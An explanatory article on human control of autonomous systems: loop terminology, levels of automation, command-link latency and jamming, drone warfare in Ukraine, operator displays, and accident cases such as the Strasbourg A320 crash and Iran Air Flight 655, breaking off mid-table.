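# Human-machine interfaces and communication between machines in autonomous systems, and when humans remain in the loop

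## Degrees of human involvement in an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that, once someone activates it, performs a task by itself. This definition, from Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers anti-lock brakes and robot vacuum cleaners as well as self-driving cars and missile defences. Someone still chooses the task, and usually someone watches the system perform it. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observes that no system so far works entirely without human control or supervision.

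A human-machine interface is the set of displays and controls through which a person learns what a machine is doing and directs it. Machines that work together also exchange messages, and a person may see very few of these. How much a person can do through an interface depends first on how the designers divided the work between person and machine. Engineers, soldiers and lawyers mostly describe that division using the image of a loop.

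### The loop and where a person can stand in it

The loop is a cycle in which a machine senses its surroundings, analyses the data, selects an action and carries it out. The action changes the surroundings, and the cycle starts again. A military version is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), developed by the US Air Force officer John Boyd. *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, 2025) dates the idea to the 1970s and counts it among the most cited and most debated in modern military thought. *Understanding "the Loop"* (Marra and McNeil, 2013) used Boyd's cycle to explain how autonomous machines work.

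A person can take part at any point in the cycle, by looking at the raw sensor picture, judging what it shows, choosing what to do or doing it. Three terms describe the person's position when an action is about to happen:

- Human in the loop: the machine does not take a given action until a person approves it.
- Human on the loop: the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
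- Human out of the loop: the machine acts with no person able to approve or stop the particular action.

The US military bases its weapons policy on nearly the same division. As the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains, the Pentagon's directive separates semi-autonomous weapons (in the loop), human-supervised ones (on the loop) and weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator (out of the loop). These categories depend on the operator's role and very little on how sophisticated the technology is. Scharre and Horowitz point out that land mines and toasters, both simple machines, have humans out of the loop once someone has activated them. By contrast, Puscas would not call a weapon autonomous as a whole if it used machine learning to find and classify a target but left the decision to a person.

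Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that have defensive weapons with a human-supervised mode. The mode is mainly used to protect bases and vehicles from attacks that arrive too fast for a person to respond to each one.

A "fire and forget" missile homes in on its target without help after launch, yet the US directive counts it as semi-autonomous because a person picked the target. That person is in the loop for the choice of target but may well be out of it during the missile's flight. Labels such as "in the loop" are therefore not very informative unless they are tied to a particular action.

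### A search aircraft under the three arrangements

Consider an uncrewed aircraft that searches a stretch of coast after a boating accident. It flies back and forth with a camera and a heat sensor, and it carries a single life raft. An operator sits at a console a long way inland. The sensor picks up something warm in the water, which could be a swimmer or could be a seal. There now has to be a decision: drop the raft, look more closely or fly on. (An armed aircraft on patrol would go through the same steps with a missile in place of the raft.)

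With a human in the loop, a rescue aircraft that detects a possible swimmer circles and sends the operator a picture with the software's tentative classification. The aircraft drops a raft only after the operator presses a button to approve it. If she is busy or the picture doesn't reach her, the aircraft doesn't drop the raft, even if there is a real swimmer in the water.

With a human on the loop, the operator's screen shows that the raft will drop in thirty seconds. She can cancel the drop if she recognises a seal, but if she is looking at something else, the raft drops anyway.

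When the human is out of the loop, the software drops the raft as soon as its confidence passes a set threshold. The operator may find out immediately or an hour later, but she cannot prevent that drop. People still influenced it by choosing the threshold, the search area and the launch time, but they made those choices before anyone knew about this particular object.

In practice, the first two arrangements differ mainly in what happens when the operator does nothing. If she doesn't respond, an approval design keeps the raft on board because the machine acts only with a person's approval, while a veto design releases it because the machine proceeds unless a person objects in time.

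The same aircraft can also use all three arrangements at once. The operator is out of the loop for small steering corrections in gusts of wind, because nobody could approve or stop each one. The software labels the objects it detects without waiting for her approval, but she can overrule a label, which puts her on the loop for identification. The designers may require her approval for the drop itself, which would put her in the loop. This is why Scharre and Horowitz call it meaningless to describe a machine as autonomous without naming the task. Their example is a self-driving car, which drives itself to a destination that a person chooses.

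A little evidence suggests that practitioners prefer such mixtures. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) built two trial interfaces for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. In one, the operator chose among tasks the system proposed. In the other, the system generated tasks from the operator's goals and carried them out. Two naval experts worked through a scenario of rising urgency and had no clear overall preference. The researchers then designed a mixed version, which gathers and interprets information largely by itself, proposes ranked actions, and requires approval for dangerous steps but not for routine manoeuvres. Two further experts favoured varying the degree of automation in this way. Four experts is a very small sample, and the researchers note that operators may lose track of which mode is active and so of who is in control.

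### Supervisory control

The search operator sets the aircraft's goals and monitors it while the machine handles the moment-to-moment control. Engineers call this supervisory control. She still supervises the flight as a whole even if she is out of the loop for some actions within it.

Much of the early thinking about human involvement came from undersea work. In the 1970s divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and fully autonomous robots for one-off jobs did not exist. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people could control remote vehicles and their mechanical arms with help from a computer. A teleoperator here is a machine that lets a person sense and handle things at a distance.

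A mechanical arm at MIT from the same period shows how supervisory control works. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator first guided the arm to the nut and recorded the position. He then entered a short program that told the arm to grip the nut, turn it half a revolution, and pull. If the arm met strong resistance, the nut was still on the bolt and the program repeated. Once the arm met little resistance, the nut was free and control returned to the operator. At any moment he could pull the control stick to take over, or press a stop button.

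A fast loop runs between the arm's sensors and its motors, and a slower one runs through the person. Wilson, Swana and colleagues suggest in *Humanwashing* (2026) that a diagram of this kind by Sheridan and his co-workers may be one of the earliest to show a human "in the loop".

### Ten levels and four stages

Three arrangements are a coarse way to divide things up. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels of automation, running from no help by the computer to no role for the person. In the shorter wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later popularised, the levels are roughly these:

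| Level | What the computer does | The person's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Does the whole job |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Chooses and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
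| 7 | Acts, then always reports what it did | Out of the loop for that action |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its own program calls for it | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Selects and carries out everything, without regard to the person | Out of the loop |

The important change comes between levels 5 and 6. From level 6 on, the computer acts even if the person does nothing, which it does not do at lower levels.

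Van Tuijn and colleagues draw the line differently. They attach loop labels to another scale, NASA's eight-level one, and place a human "in the loop" at a level where the system carries out its own proposal if the operator has not chosen in time. By the definitions above, that human is on the loop, because the system acts if the operator does nothing. They also describe the operator as "on the loop" where she can intervene only after an action has begun. This makes sense for a boat that needs an hour to reach its destination, but much less for a life raft, which nobody can call back once it has left the aircraft.

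A single number also can't show that different parts of a job may be automated to different degrees. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split the work into four stages that correspond fairly closely to the steps of the loop: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. The search aircraft might point its own camera (high automation of acquisition) and rank the objects it finds (fairly high automation of analysis), while a person alone decides whether to drop the raft (low automation of decision). After she approves, the machine might calculate the release point and drop the raft without further help (high automation of implementation).

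How well people perform depends partly on which stage of a task is automated. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people did a simulated control task at various levels of automation, with automation that sometimes failed. While it worked, people benefited most from having the machine carry out the actions. After a failure, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Automating the choice among options lowered workload and improved people's awareness of the situation, but improved performance only slightly. Results were worse when person and machine generated the options together than when either did so alone. This was one laboratory simulation, so the details may not carry over to a cockpit or a control room. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted this pattern from a single overall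 level of automation.

Scales of this kind have spread widely. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI software agents by risk, traces the levels of driving automation back to the undersea scale and cites them as proof that such scales can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines five levels for AI software agents, which run on language models, by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

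### The objection to levels

Many researchers think levels direct attention to the wrong thing. A level describes what the machine does, but people usually want to know how well the person and the machine work together. Levels also vary from author to author. Scharre and Horowitz say this led the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, to abandon the concept in 2012. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, object on empirical grounds. They agree with Kaber, another researcher in the field, that the existing models may not predict how operators behave in real complex systems.

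Wilson and colleagues criticize the loop metaphor itself. In robotics, information flows from the sensors and instructions flow back to the motors, which forms an actual loop. A program that recommends decisions about people often has no such return path. Saying that it has a "human in the loop" therefore doesn't specify what the person can see, when she can intervene or whether her intervention has any effect. They call the reassuring use of the phrase "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

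A review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies found that combinations of humans and AI did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. Adding a person to a good machine therefore does not automatically produce a better decision. However, a combination could do worse than the better partner and still beat a person working alone. Besides accuracy, people may want a human involved to answer for the outcome.

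Defenders of levels can reply that a level still specifies who acts by default. This seems right, and the critics largely accept it. Wilson and colleagues, who are among those critics, say designers should consider whether the machine acts unless halted or acts only when instructed. Endsley, in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, treats the level of autonomy as a choice that designers make separately for each function, alongside other choices about the interaction. Used this way, a level provides limited but useful information. An investigator who learns that the life raft drops unless someone objects knows something important about the search aircraft, but she still needs to find out whether the operator could make out the picture and how many other aircraft the operator was watching at the time. Whether the operator had meaningful human control depends on facts like these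 as well as on the default.

### Two meanings of "out of the loop"

The phrase "out of the loop" causes confusion because it has two senses. In system design, it concerns a loop of control. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use it to describe a supervisor who has lost situation awareness. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. Wilson and colleagues trace the human-factors use to a 1995 paper by Endsley and Kiris, which they read as being mainly about a loop of information, as when a colleague promises to keep someone "in the loop".

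Having a role in controlling a system and being aware of what it is doing do not always go together. A search operator who has approved forty drops in a row without really looking at the pictures is in the loop by design but has lost track of events. A technician watching live video of a fully automatic drop may understand exactly what is happening but be unable to stop it. Endsley describes an "automation conundrum": as a system becomes more automated and more reliable, its overseers become less likely to notice critical information and take over when they need to.

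Human Rights Watch (2013), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, applies the term "fully autonomous weapons" both to systems with no human input and to systems with a human on the loop whose supervision is too limited to make a practical difference. The US directive has a separate category for weapons that an operator can monitor and halt. A weapon whose operator has a stop button but little chance to use it could therefore count as human-supervised under the directive and as fully autonomous under Human Rights Watch's definition.

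## The communication link between operator and machine

The command link is the channel that carries a person's orders to a remote machine and brings the machine's data back. Without it, a stop button on an inland console would have no effect on the aircraft. Puscas points out that remote operators sense the machine only through an interface. The interface can show only what the link delivers, so the link limits what the operator can know. It also limits how soon her orders can take effect.

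### What travels on the link

Suppose the search aircraft from the previous section detects something warm in the water. Its computer compresses, encrypts and transmits the picture, along with status data such as position, speed, remaining fuel and current mode. The operator looks at the picture and approves a drop. The link carries her order to the aircraft, which returns an acknowledgement, a short message confirming that the order arrived.

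Without acknowledgements, the operator couldn't tell a lost order from one the aircraft was still carrying out. But acknowledgements can also get lost, and then she may send the same order twice. Repeating "fly to this point" does no harm, but repeating "drop a raft" could waste a second raft. Designers therefore number the orders so the machine can discard duplicates.

The two directions need very different amounts of bandwidth, the quantity of data a link can carry per second. Uncompressed high-definition video (1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 24 bits per pixel, 30 pictures a second) takes about 1.5 billion bits per second. Compression reduces this to a few million, partly by throwing away detail. An order may need only a few hundred bits. When bandwidth falls, the picture degrades long before the orders are affected, so an operator may still be able to release the raft when the picture is too coarse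 to show whether the object is a swimmer or a seal.

Radio signals weaken with distance, and hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth block them. Over flat ground, an aircraft 1,000 metres up can reach a ground station about 130 km away, but at 10 metres the limit is about 13 km. A drone that dives towards the ground can therefore lose contact with its operator just as it arrives.

Relays extend the link's range but have drawbacks. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study of military technology in Ukraine, describes reliable communication as the central constraint on ground robots there. Developers have tried relay drones, which the enemy detects easily, and the Starlink satellite network, which can drop out under foliage.

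### The delay of a satellite link

Latency is the delay between sending a message and its arrival or effect. A geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, orbits at about 36,000 km. A message from the aircraft has to go up to the satellite and down again, and radio waves travel at about 300,000 km per second:

- One way: (36,000 + 36,000) / 300,000 = 0.24 seconds.
- From an event to the arrival of an order responding to it: 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48 seconds.

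The second figure is the delay before any processing or human reaction time is added. A car at 100 km/h would travel about 13 metres during that delay.

Satellites in low orbit greatly shorten the signal's path. At an altitude of 550 km, the trip up and down takes less than 0.004 seconds, and most of the remaining delay comes from routing and processing. Distance can be a poor guide to latency. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study from March 2025, lists signal delays of two to three seconds among the difficulties of Ukrainian drone pilots. In that time, a truck at 40 km/h moves 22 to 33 metres. A direct radio signal covers 10 km in about 0.03 milliseconds, so nearly all of such a delay must come from equipment along the way.

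### Experiments with delayed control

In the 1960s William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan at MIT studied people operating a simple remote hand with delays of roughly one to three seconds. The operators made a movement, stopped, and waited to see the result before making the next one. This "move and wait" strategy is sensible because someone who steers continuously from a delayed picture keeps correcting errors that are already gone, and so overshoots.

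Each time an operator stops to wait for delayed feedback, the task takes roughly one delay longer, so a job with eight stops takes about 24 seconds longer when the delay is three seconds. In a 1967 article, Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control as a solution, since a computer at the machine's end of the link can make small corrections without waiting for signals from the operator.

Much shorter delays also impair performance. Scott MacKenzie and Colin Ware (1993) had people move a cursor to targets on a screen. With a lag of 225 milliseconds, movements took 64% longer and errors rose by 214%, compared with almost no lag. Lag added more time on harder targets.

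A driver in traffic can't move and wait. Stefan Neumeier and colleagues (2019) tested 28 people in a driving simulator and found that a delay of about 300 milliseconds already made their driving worse. Varying delays did not consistently do so, which is slightly surprising because a constant lag might seem easier to adapt to. A simulator study of this size can't establish a safe limit for real roads. At 50 km/h, a car travels about four metres in 300 milliseconds, and the geostationary link's delay is much longer, at 480 milliseconds.

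The delay on a satellite link is tolerable at cruising height but can be dangerous a few metres above a runway, so for years the US Air Force divided Predator and Reaper flights between two crews. One crew near the runway handled takeoff and landing over a direct radio link, and another, often on a different continent, flew the rest of the mission by satellite.

### Encryption, jamming and spoofing

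Encryption scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. In 2009 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that militants in Iraq had captured video from US Predators with a $26 program, because the aircraft transmitted it unencrypted. The militants could watch the video but couldn't control the aircraft. Authentication lets a machine reject orders that don't come from its operator. Neither encryption nor authentication stops someone from blocking the link.

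Jamming blocks a link by drowning the real signal in noise. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so the transmitter closer to the receiver has an advantage. If the operator is 10 km from a drone and a jammer of equal power is 200 metres from the drone, the jammer is 50 times closer and its signal arrives 2,500 times stronger. Small jammers can therefore protect the area around a vehicle. CSIS describes Russian portable devices that cover a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, as well as large jammers that disrupt much wider areas.

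One defence against jamming is to change frequency. The American company Skydio told CSIS that its older X2 drone operated on fixed frequencies because its designers had followed US requirements from the early 2010s, when jamming was a minor concern. The X2 struggled badly in Ukraine.

Spoofing means sending false signals that look genuine. The usual target is satellite navigation, which is separate from the command link but matters just as much to control. In 2012 Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas sent false GPS signals to a small uncrewed helicopter. Its navigation system registered a false climb, so the autopilot dived, and a safety pilot had to take over. An operator usually notices jamming because the picture breaks up, but during spoofing the picture can stay clear while the position shown is plausible but wrong.

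Interference with navigation can also cause weapons that have no operator after launch to miss their targets. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, Russian electronic warfare cut the accuracy of Excalibur guided artillery shells from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive.

### What the machine does when the link fails

Lost-link behaviour is what a machine is programmed to do when its command link fails. Typically the ground station sends a regular signal, and the machine starts a timer when the signal stops. Once the timer passes a limit, the machine follows one of a few programmed courses:

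| Behaviour | What the machine does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Goes back to a set point | Needs working navigation, and in war may lead an enemy to the operator |
| Hold | Circles, hovers or stops | Fuel runs out, or a stopped car blocks a lane |
| Land | Comes down at once or at a nearby site | May come down on people or in enemy hands |
| Continue | Carries on with its task | Acts on instructions that events have overtaken |

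Designers often combine these. A drone might hold for two minutes, then return, and land early if its battery runs low. A short timer makes the drone abandon useful work at every brief gap in the link, while a long one lets it continue unsupervised for some time.

When people choose among these courses in advance, they are also deciding how much control the operator will have. Suppose the search aircraft loses its link after it detects a warm object but before the operator approves the drop. If "continue" only means "keep searching", the aircraft still needs her approval to release the raft. If it also allows the software to release the raft by itself, a system designed to require approval becomes one with the human out of the loop whenever bad weather cuts the link, and the operator may not know that this has happened.

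Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, divide measures of human control over weapons into limits on the weapon (its targets, area, duration and fail-safes), control of the environment, and supervision during use. If the communication link breaks, operators can no longer supervise the weapon, and only the controls they set beforehand remain. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons addressed this risk by requiring designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, after a loss of communications, the weapon would not select and engage targets that an operator had not already selected.

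The procedure programmed for a lost link can also fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault kept it from following its return procedure, and it entered restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control.

### The jamming race in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has put command links under more pressure than any other conflict. Kostiuk and colleagues trace the sequence of events. In spring 2022, Ukrainian units used commercial camera drones to find Russian columns 8 to 10 km away. Russia brought in truck-mounted jammers, and the Ukrainians responded with signal amplifiers and remote antennas. Explosive first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target while watching video from the drone's camera, appeared in early 2023. Over that year, jammers shrank from trucks of several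 tonnes to devices of 1 to 30 kg, while listening units identified the frequencies drones were using.

Ukrainian operators told CSIS that missions by small, cheap FPV drones typically succeeded only about 10 to 15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots usually managed 30 to 50%. Jamming, some of it from their own side, was only part of the reason. Pilots also had to cope with signal delay, bad weather, obstacles that blocked the radio signal, and moving targets.

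Engineers on both sides kept improving the radios. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* describes Russian drones that use mesh radio, in which machines can relay one another's signals. But the operator's position changed much more when engineers replaced the radio with a cable or let the drone complete the last part of the flight without the operator.

### Fibre-optic drones

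A fibre-optic drone carries a reel of thin glass fibre that unwinds behind it. Orders and video travel through the fibre as light, so radio jammers can't interrupt them, and the drone gives off no radio signal for an enemy to locate. Light takes about 0.1 milliseconds to pass through 20 km of glass, so the cable itself adds almost no delay. The pilot can watch and steer the drone, or turn it away, until the moment of impact.

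Kostiuk and colleagues report that fibre-optic drones can fly just above the ground, along trenches and even inside buildings, where radio would often fail. But they are heavier, slower and harder to control than radio drones, and their cables can break. Amos Chapple of Radio Svoboda describes a fence-like Ukrainian device that snags and cuts the fibres.

Ukraine experimented with the technology from 2022 but struggled to produce it in quantity. Russia's large-scale adoption in 2024 surprised Ukraine, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). The drones then played a key part in Russia's successes in the Kursk region, Euromaidan Press (2025) reported. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, conceded that Russia led in quantity and range of application, and in January 2026 he still described Ukraine as "catching up".

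Ukraine caught up quickly. Its military received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through the Defense Procurement Agency in 2025, and by April 2026 that year's deliveries had passed 92% of that total, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). By September, fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026). The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, so its share may not be typical. Ukraine built more than two million FPV drones in 2024. If output stayed at least that high in 2025, the 374,000 fibre-optic drones delivered that year were less than a fifth of the total.

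Ranges have grown as well. Kostiuk and colleagues give 5 to 15 km for the cables of 2024 and 10 to 25 km for later Russian drones, with some reports of 50 and 65 km. The Atlantic Council mentions a Ukrainian model that reaches about 40 km. *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026) reported in November that reels of that length were on sale in Russia. Their sale is weaker evidence of range than a flight over that distance would be, because a longer cable is heavier and more likely to snag.

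### Onboard guidance for the last stretch

The other approach is to let the drone steer itself near the target, where the link may fail. The pilot flies the drone into the area by radio, finds a target on the video and confirms it. A small onboard computer then follows that object from one camera image to the next and steers towards it. Simple versions track the contrast between the object and its background, while more advanced ones use machine learning to recognise types of object. In Ukraine this is known as "last-mile" guidance, although it may cover only a few hundred metres.

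CSIS found that such systems could lock on to a target from about 1 km away in combat and up to 2 km in good conditions. A drone can therefore lock on before it enters a small jammer's range, then fly through the jamming without commands from its operator.

CSIS reports that success rates rose from around 10 to 20% to around 70 to 80%, and that units needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The two claims are roughly consistent: at a success rate of 10 to 20%, a unit uses five to ten drones per hit on average, and at 70 to 80%, fewer than two. But the figures come from interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers, some of whom had products to sell, and nobody ran a controlled comparison. Success also meant striking within a "reasonable radius", not necessarily at a tank's weakest point.

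A Ukrainian pilot named Bohdan, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and performed poorly with vehicles on uneven ground.

These systems were rare at first. In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to less than 0.5% of the FPV drones the country built that year. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) writes that large-scale use began in 2025 on short-range FPV drones and in 2026 on longer-range "middle strike" drones. He thinks AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem.

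RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, describes these longer-range drones as homing in semi-autonomously over 30 to 200 km, mostly too far for current cables. Analysts counted 130 strikes by them on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026 alone. The count is good evidence of wide use, but it doesn't give a success rate because nobody knows how many drones missed.

### Tracking a target and choosing one

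Reports often call all of these drones "autonomous", whether or not a person chose the target. If a pilot selects a truck for the drone to follow and the link then fails, she has chosen the target but is out of the loop for the rest of the flight, as with a fire-and-forget missile. At 20 metres a second, a drone takes 50 seconds to cover the last kilometre. If the truck stopped beside a bus in that time, nobody could call the drone off.

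Software can also help choose a target while a person still makes the decision. Vasyl Martyshchenko of Radio Svoboda quotes a Ukrainian user who was delighted that the AI spots and marks targets a kilometre away that the pilot may not see. If the pilot has to confirm the mark, this is an approval design, though she may be approving something she can barely see.

Software that chooses a target and strikes it without approval is a different case. CSIS in March 2025 and Kostiuk and colleagues in February 2026 both found that humans in Ukraine generally kept the decision to attack. There was at least one exception. A Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed in 2026 that ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut two years earlier with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and had killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), relaying a *New Scientist*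 report, describes the attack as a one-off test.

In July 2026 Viktor Kostenko (2026) of the Ukrainian outlet DSnews reported a defence ministry adviser's warning that Russia had begun mass use of an autonomous, AI-equipped version of its Molniya attack drone in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Three days later, on 6 July, one exploded near a petrol station there and killed three civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) says experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

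According to The Insider, which summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*, operators chose the petrol station and directed the drone there, and its software picked a target by itself in the final stretch. Developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded short of its target.

There is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drones. Meduza (2026) reports that investigators found cameras and an Nvidia minicomputer in the wreckage but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting radio signals. It is harder to establish from the wreckage what the software was meant to detect. A drone without a command link has no lost-link behaviour, because it flies entirely on instructions that people gave before launch.

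By November 2026 Russia was also expanding its use of Molniya drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026). Jamming the command link stops neither version, but the pilot of the cabled version can still turn it away if, for example, a bus pulls into a targeted petrol station.

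## What the operator's display must show

The pilot of a cable-guided drone can spare a bus only if she notices it. The cable carries the picture to her screen, but whether she notices the bus depends on how the designers arranged the screen, what they left off it, and how much else she has to watch.

### From sensor readings to a usable picture

Suppose the search aircraft's heat sensor measures the temperature at 640 by 512 points, 30 times a second. No operator could use a list of nearly ten million readings every second, so software groups neighbouring points that are warmer than the sea into one object. It matches that object from each picture to the next to produce a track, which is a record of the object's movement. The software then works out the object's position from the camera's angle, compares its shape with stored examples and draws a box on the map labelled "possible swimmer".

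Each step discards information. The grouping may merge two swimmers holding on to each other, and the matching may jump from a swimmer to a nearby buoy without any visible change to the box on the screen. The label leaves out the second most likely answer, which may have been "seal".

An interface also turns a person's actions into commands for the machine. Puscas describes studies of reconnaissance drones in which operators wanted to "fly the camera", pointing it where they needed to look while the aircraft flew itself. Designers therefore concentrated on interfaces without direct control of roll, pitch and yaw. She writes that before the 1980s, interfaces mostly reflected what the engineers who built a system considered essential.

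### Three levels of situation awareness

Endsley's standard account, from 1995, treats the three parts of situation awareness as levels: perception, comprehension and projection.

The search operator's screen supports perception with a box around the warm object, a fuel gauge and a small clock showing that the picture is four seconds old. For comprehension, she has to relate these facts to her task. A shaded area on the map could help by marking where the current may have carried someone since the accident. If the object lies inside that area, it is more likely to be a swimmer.

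A line showing the object's expected drift helps the operator project its future position. In a current of half a metre per second, a swimmer drifts 300 metres in ten minutes, so a raft aimed at the old position would land well out of reach. A countdown could show how long the aircraft can stay before it has to return.

An operator can do well at one level and badly at the next. She might read the fuel and the distance home correctly but not realise that she has time for only one more pass. The display can calculate this for her, but then she depends on the designers' assumptions about wind and current, which may be wrong on the day.

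### Observability, predictability and directability

Endsley's levels describe what goes on in the operator's head. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) starts from the working relationship between person and machine, and names three properties that an interface should support.

| Property | Meaning for the operator | A screen element for the search aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | She can see the machine's relevant status and what it has registered about the task and surroundings | A line beside the heat picture: "Circling object 7. Raft on board. Link good." |
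| Predictability | She can foresee its actions well enough to plan around them | A dotted path for the next two minutes, with the course it will take if the link fails |
| Directability | She can influence what it does | Buttons to look closer, approve the drop or relabel the object as a seal |

In a 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, cited by Johnson and colleagues, a science team worked remotely with a robot in a desert. The scientists couldn't watch the robot carry out their commands, so they lacked the context to sort out problems. They also struggled to work out why it had made certain decisions, and they didn't have the authority to change some of its actions.

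An operator can direct a machine by answering its questions as well as by giving it commands. Fong's 2001 work on "collaborative control" let a robot send its operator questions, such as whether the objects ahead were rocks and whether it could drive through. If no answer came in time, the robot acted on its own assessment. An operator who doesn't know about that default may think the robot is still waiting for her.

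Johnson and colleagues aim to give the operator sufficient information, since too much can be as big a problem as too little. Their team used this approach and came first in a 2013 US robotics contest in which 26 teams controlled a simulated disaster-response robot. But a single win can't show how much was due to the design method and how much to the team's skill.

### Strasbourg and mode confusion

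Many machines respond to the same input differently depending on their mode. Mode confusion occurs when a person acts as if the machine were in one mode while it is in another.

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died. The captain had flown 8,806 hours, but only 162 of them in an A320, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the Accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993).

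The A320's autopilot had two descent modes, one in which the pilot set an angle in degrees and another in which the pilot set a rate in feet per minute. Both modes used the same knob and display window, and the pilot switched between them with a push-button. *Airbus A320-111*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, explains that "-3.3" in the window meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, while "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

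The captain had briefed an angle of 3.3 degrees. At 140 knots, that means losing about 800 feet a minute, which is also the normal rate given in RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*. The aircraft actually descended at about 3,300. It started at 5,000 feet and hit the mountain at 2,620, a loss of 2,380 feet:

- At 800 feet per minute: about three minutes.
- At 3,300 feet per minute: about 43 seconds.

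The crew had well under a minute to notice. About 30 seconds into the descent, the captain remarked that they needed to watch it, and 15 seconds later the aircraft hit the ground.

Investigators judged a mistake over the mode highly probable but couldn't prove it. They thought a fault in the control unit was very unlikely. The two pilots had also never flown together, and they communicated badly and left out required callouts. The aircraft had no ground-proximity warning system because Air Inter had chosen not to install one after early versions gave many false alarms.

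The cockpit showed which mode was active, as its certification conditions required. But the Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* criticized new aircraft for generally indicating modes in small characters, which a pilot had to look at directly and decode. A pilot who only glanced at them could misunderstand what the autopilot was doing. Both pilots were concentrating on the horizontal path. The navigation screen showed the aircraft's horizontal position on a map but had no equivalent picture of the descent and the high ground below.

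The Commission wanted the main flight display to show the selected angle or rate too, and the control window to show an unambiguous number. The window later showed a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-3300" rather than "-33". The Commission doubted that better training would have been enough, because something could disrupt even a well-trained crew's cross-checking.

The search aircraft could have the same problem if "30" on its raft panel meant seconds until release in one mode and metres above the water in another. Printing the unit beside the number would help. Showing the planned release point as a moving marker on the map would probably help more, because the operator would see the effect of the setting without needing to remember the mode.

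### Flight 655: what the system recorded

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once and displays them to the crew. Aegis also recorded its data, so investigators could compare it with what the crew remembered.

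The comparison below comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The speeds come from *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the head of the U.S. Navy's history command.

| | What the record or later analysis showed | How the crew read it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The airliner sent a civilian identification code; a military code registered early on and didn't return | An Iranian F-14 fighter |
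| Altitude | A steady climb, to above 13,000 feet when the captain decided to fire | A descent towards the ship |
| Speed | About 360 knots | 450 knots |
| Route | Within a 20-mile-wide air corridor, 3 or 4 miles from its centre | Suspiciously far from the centre for an airliner |

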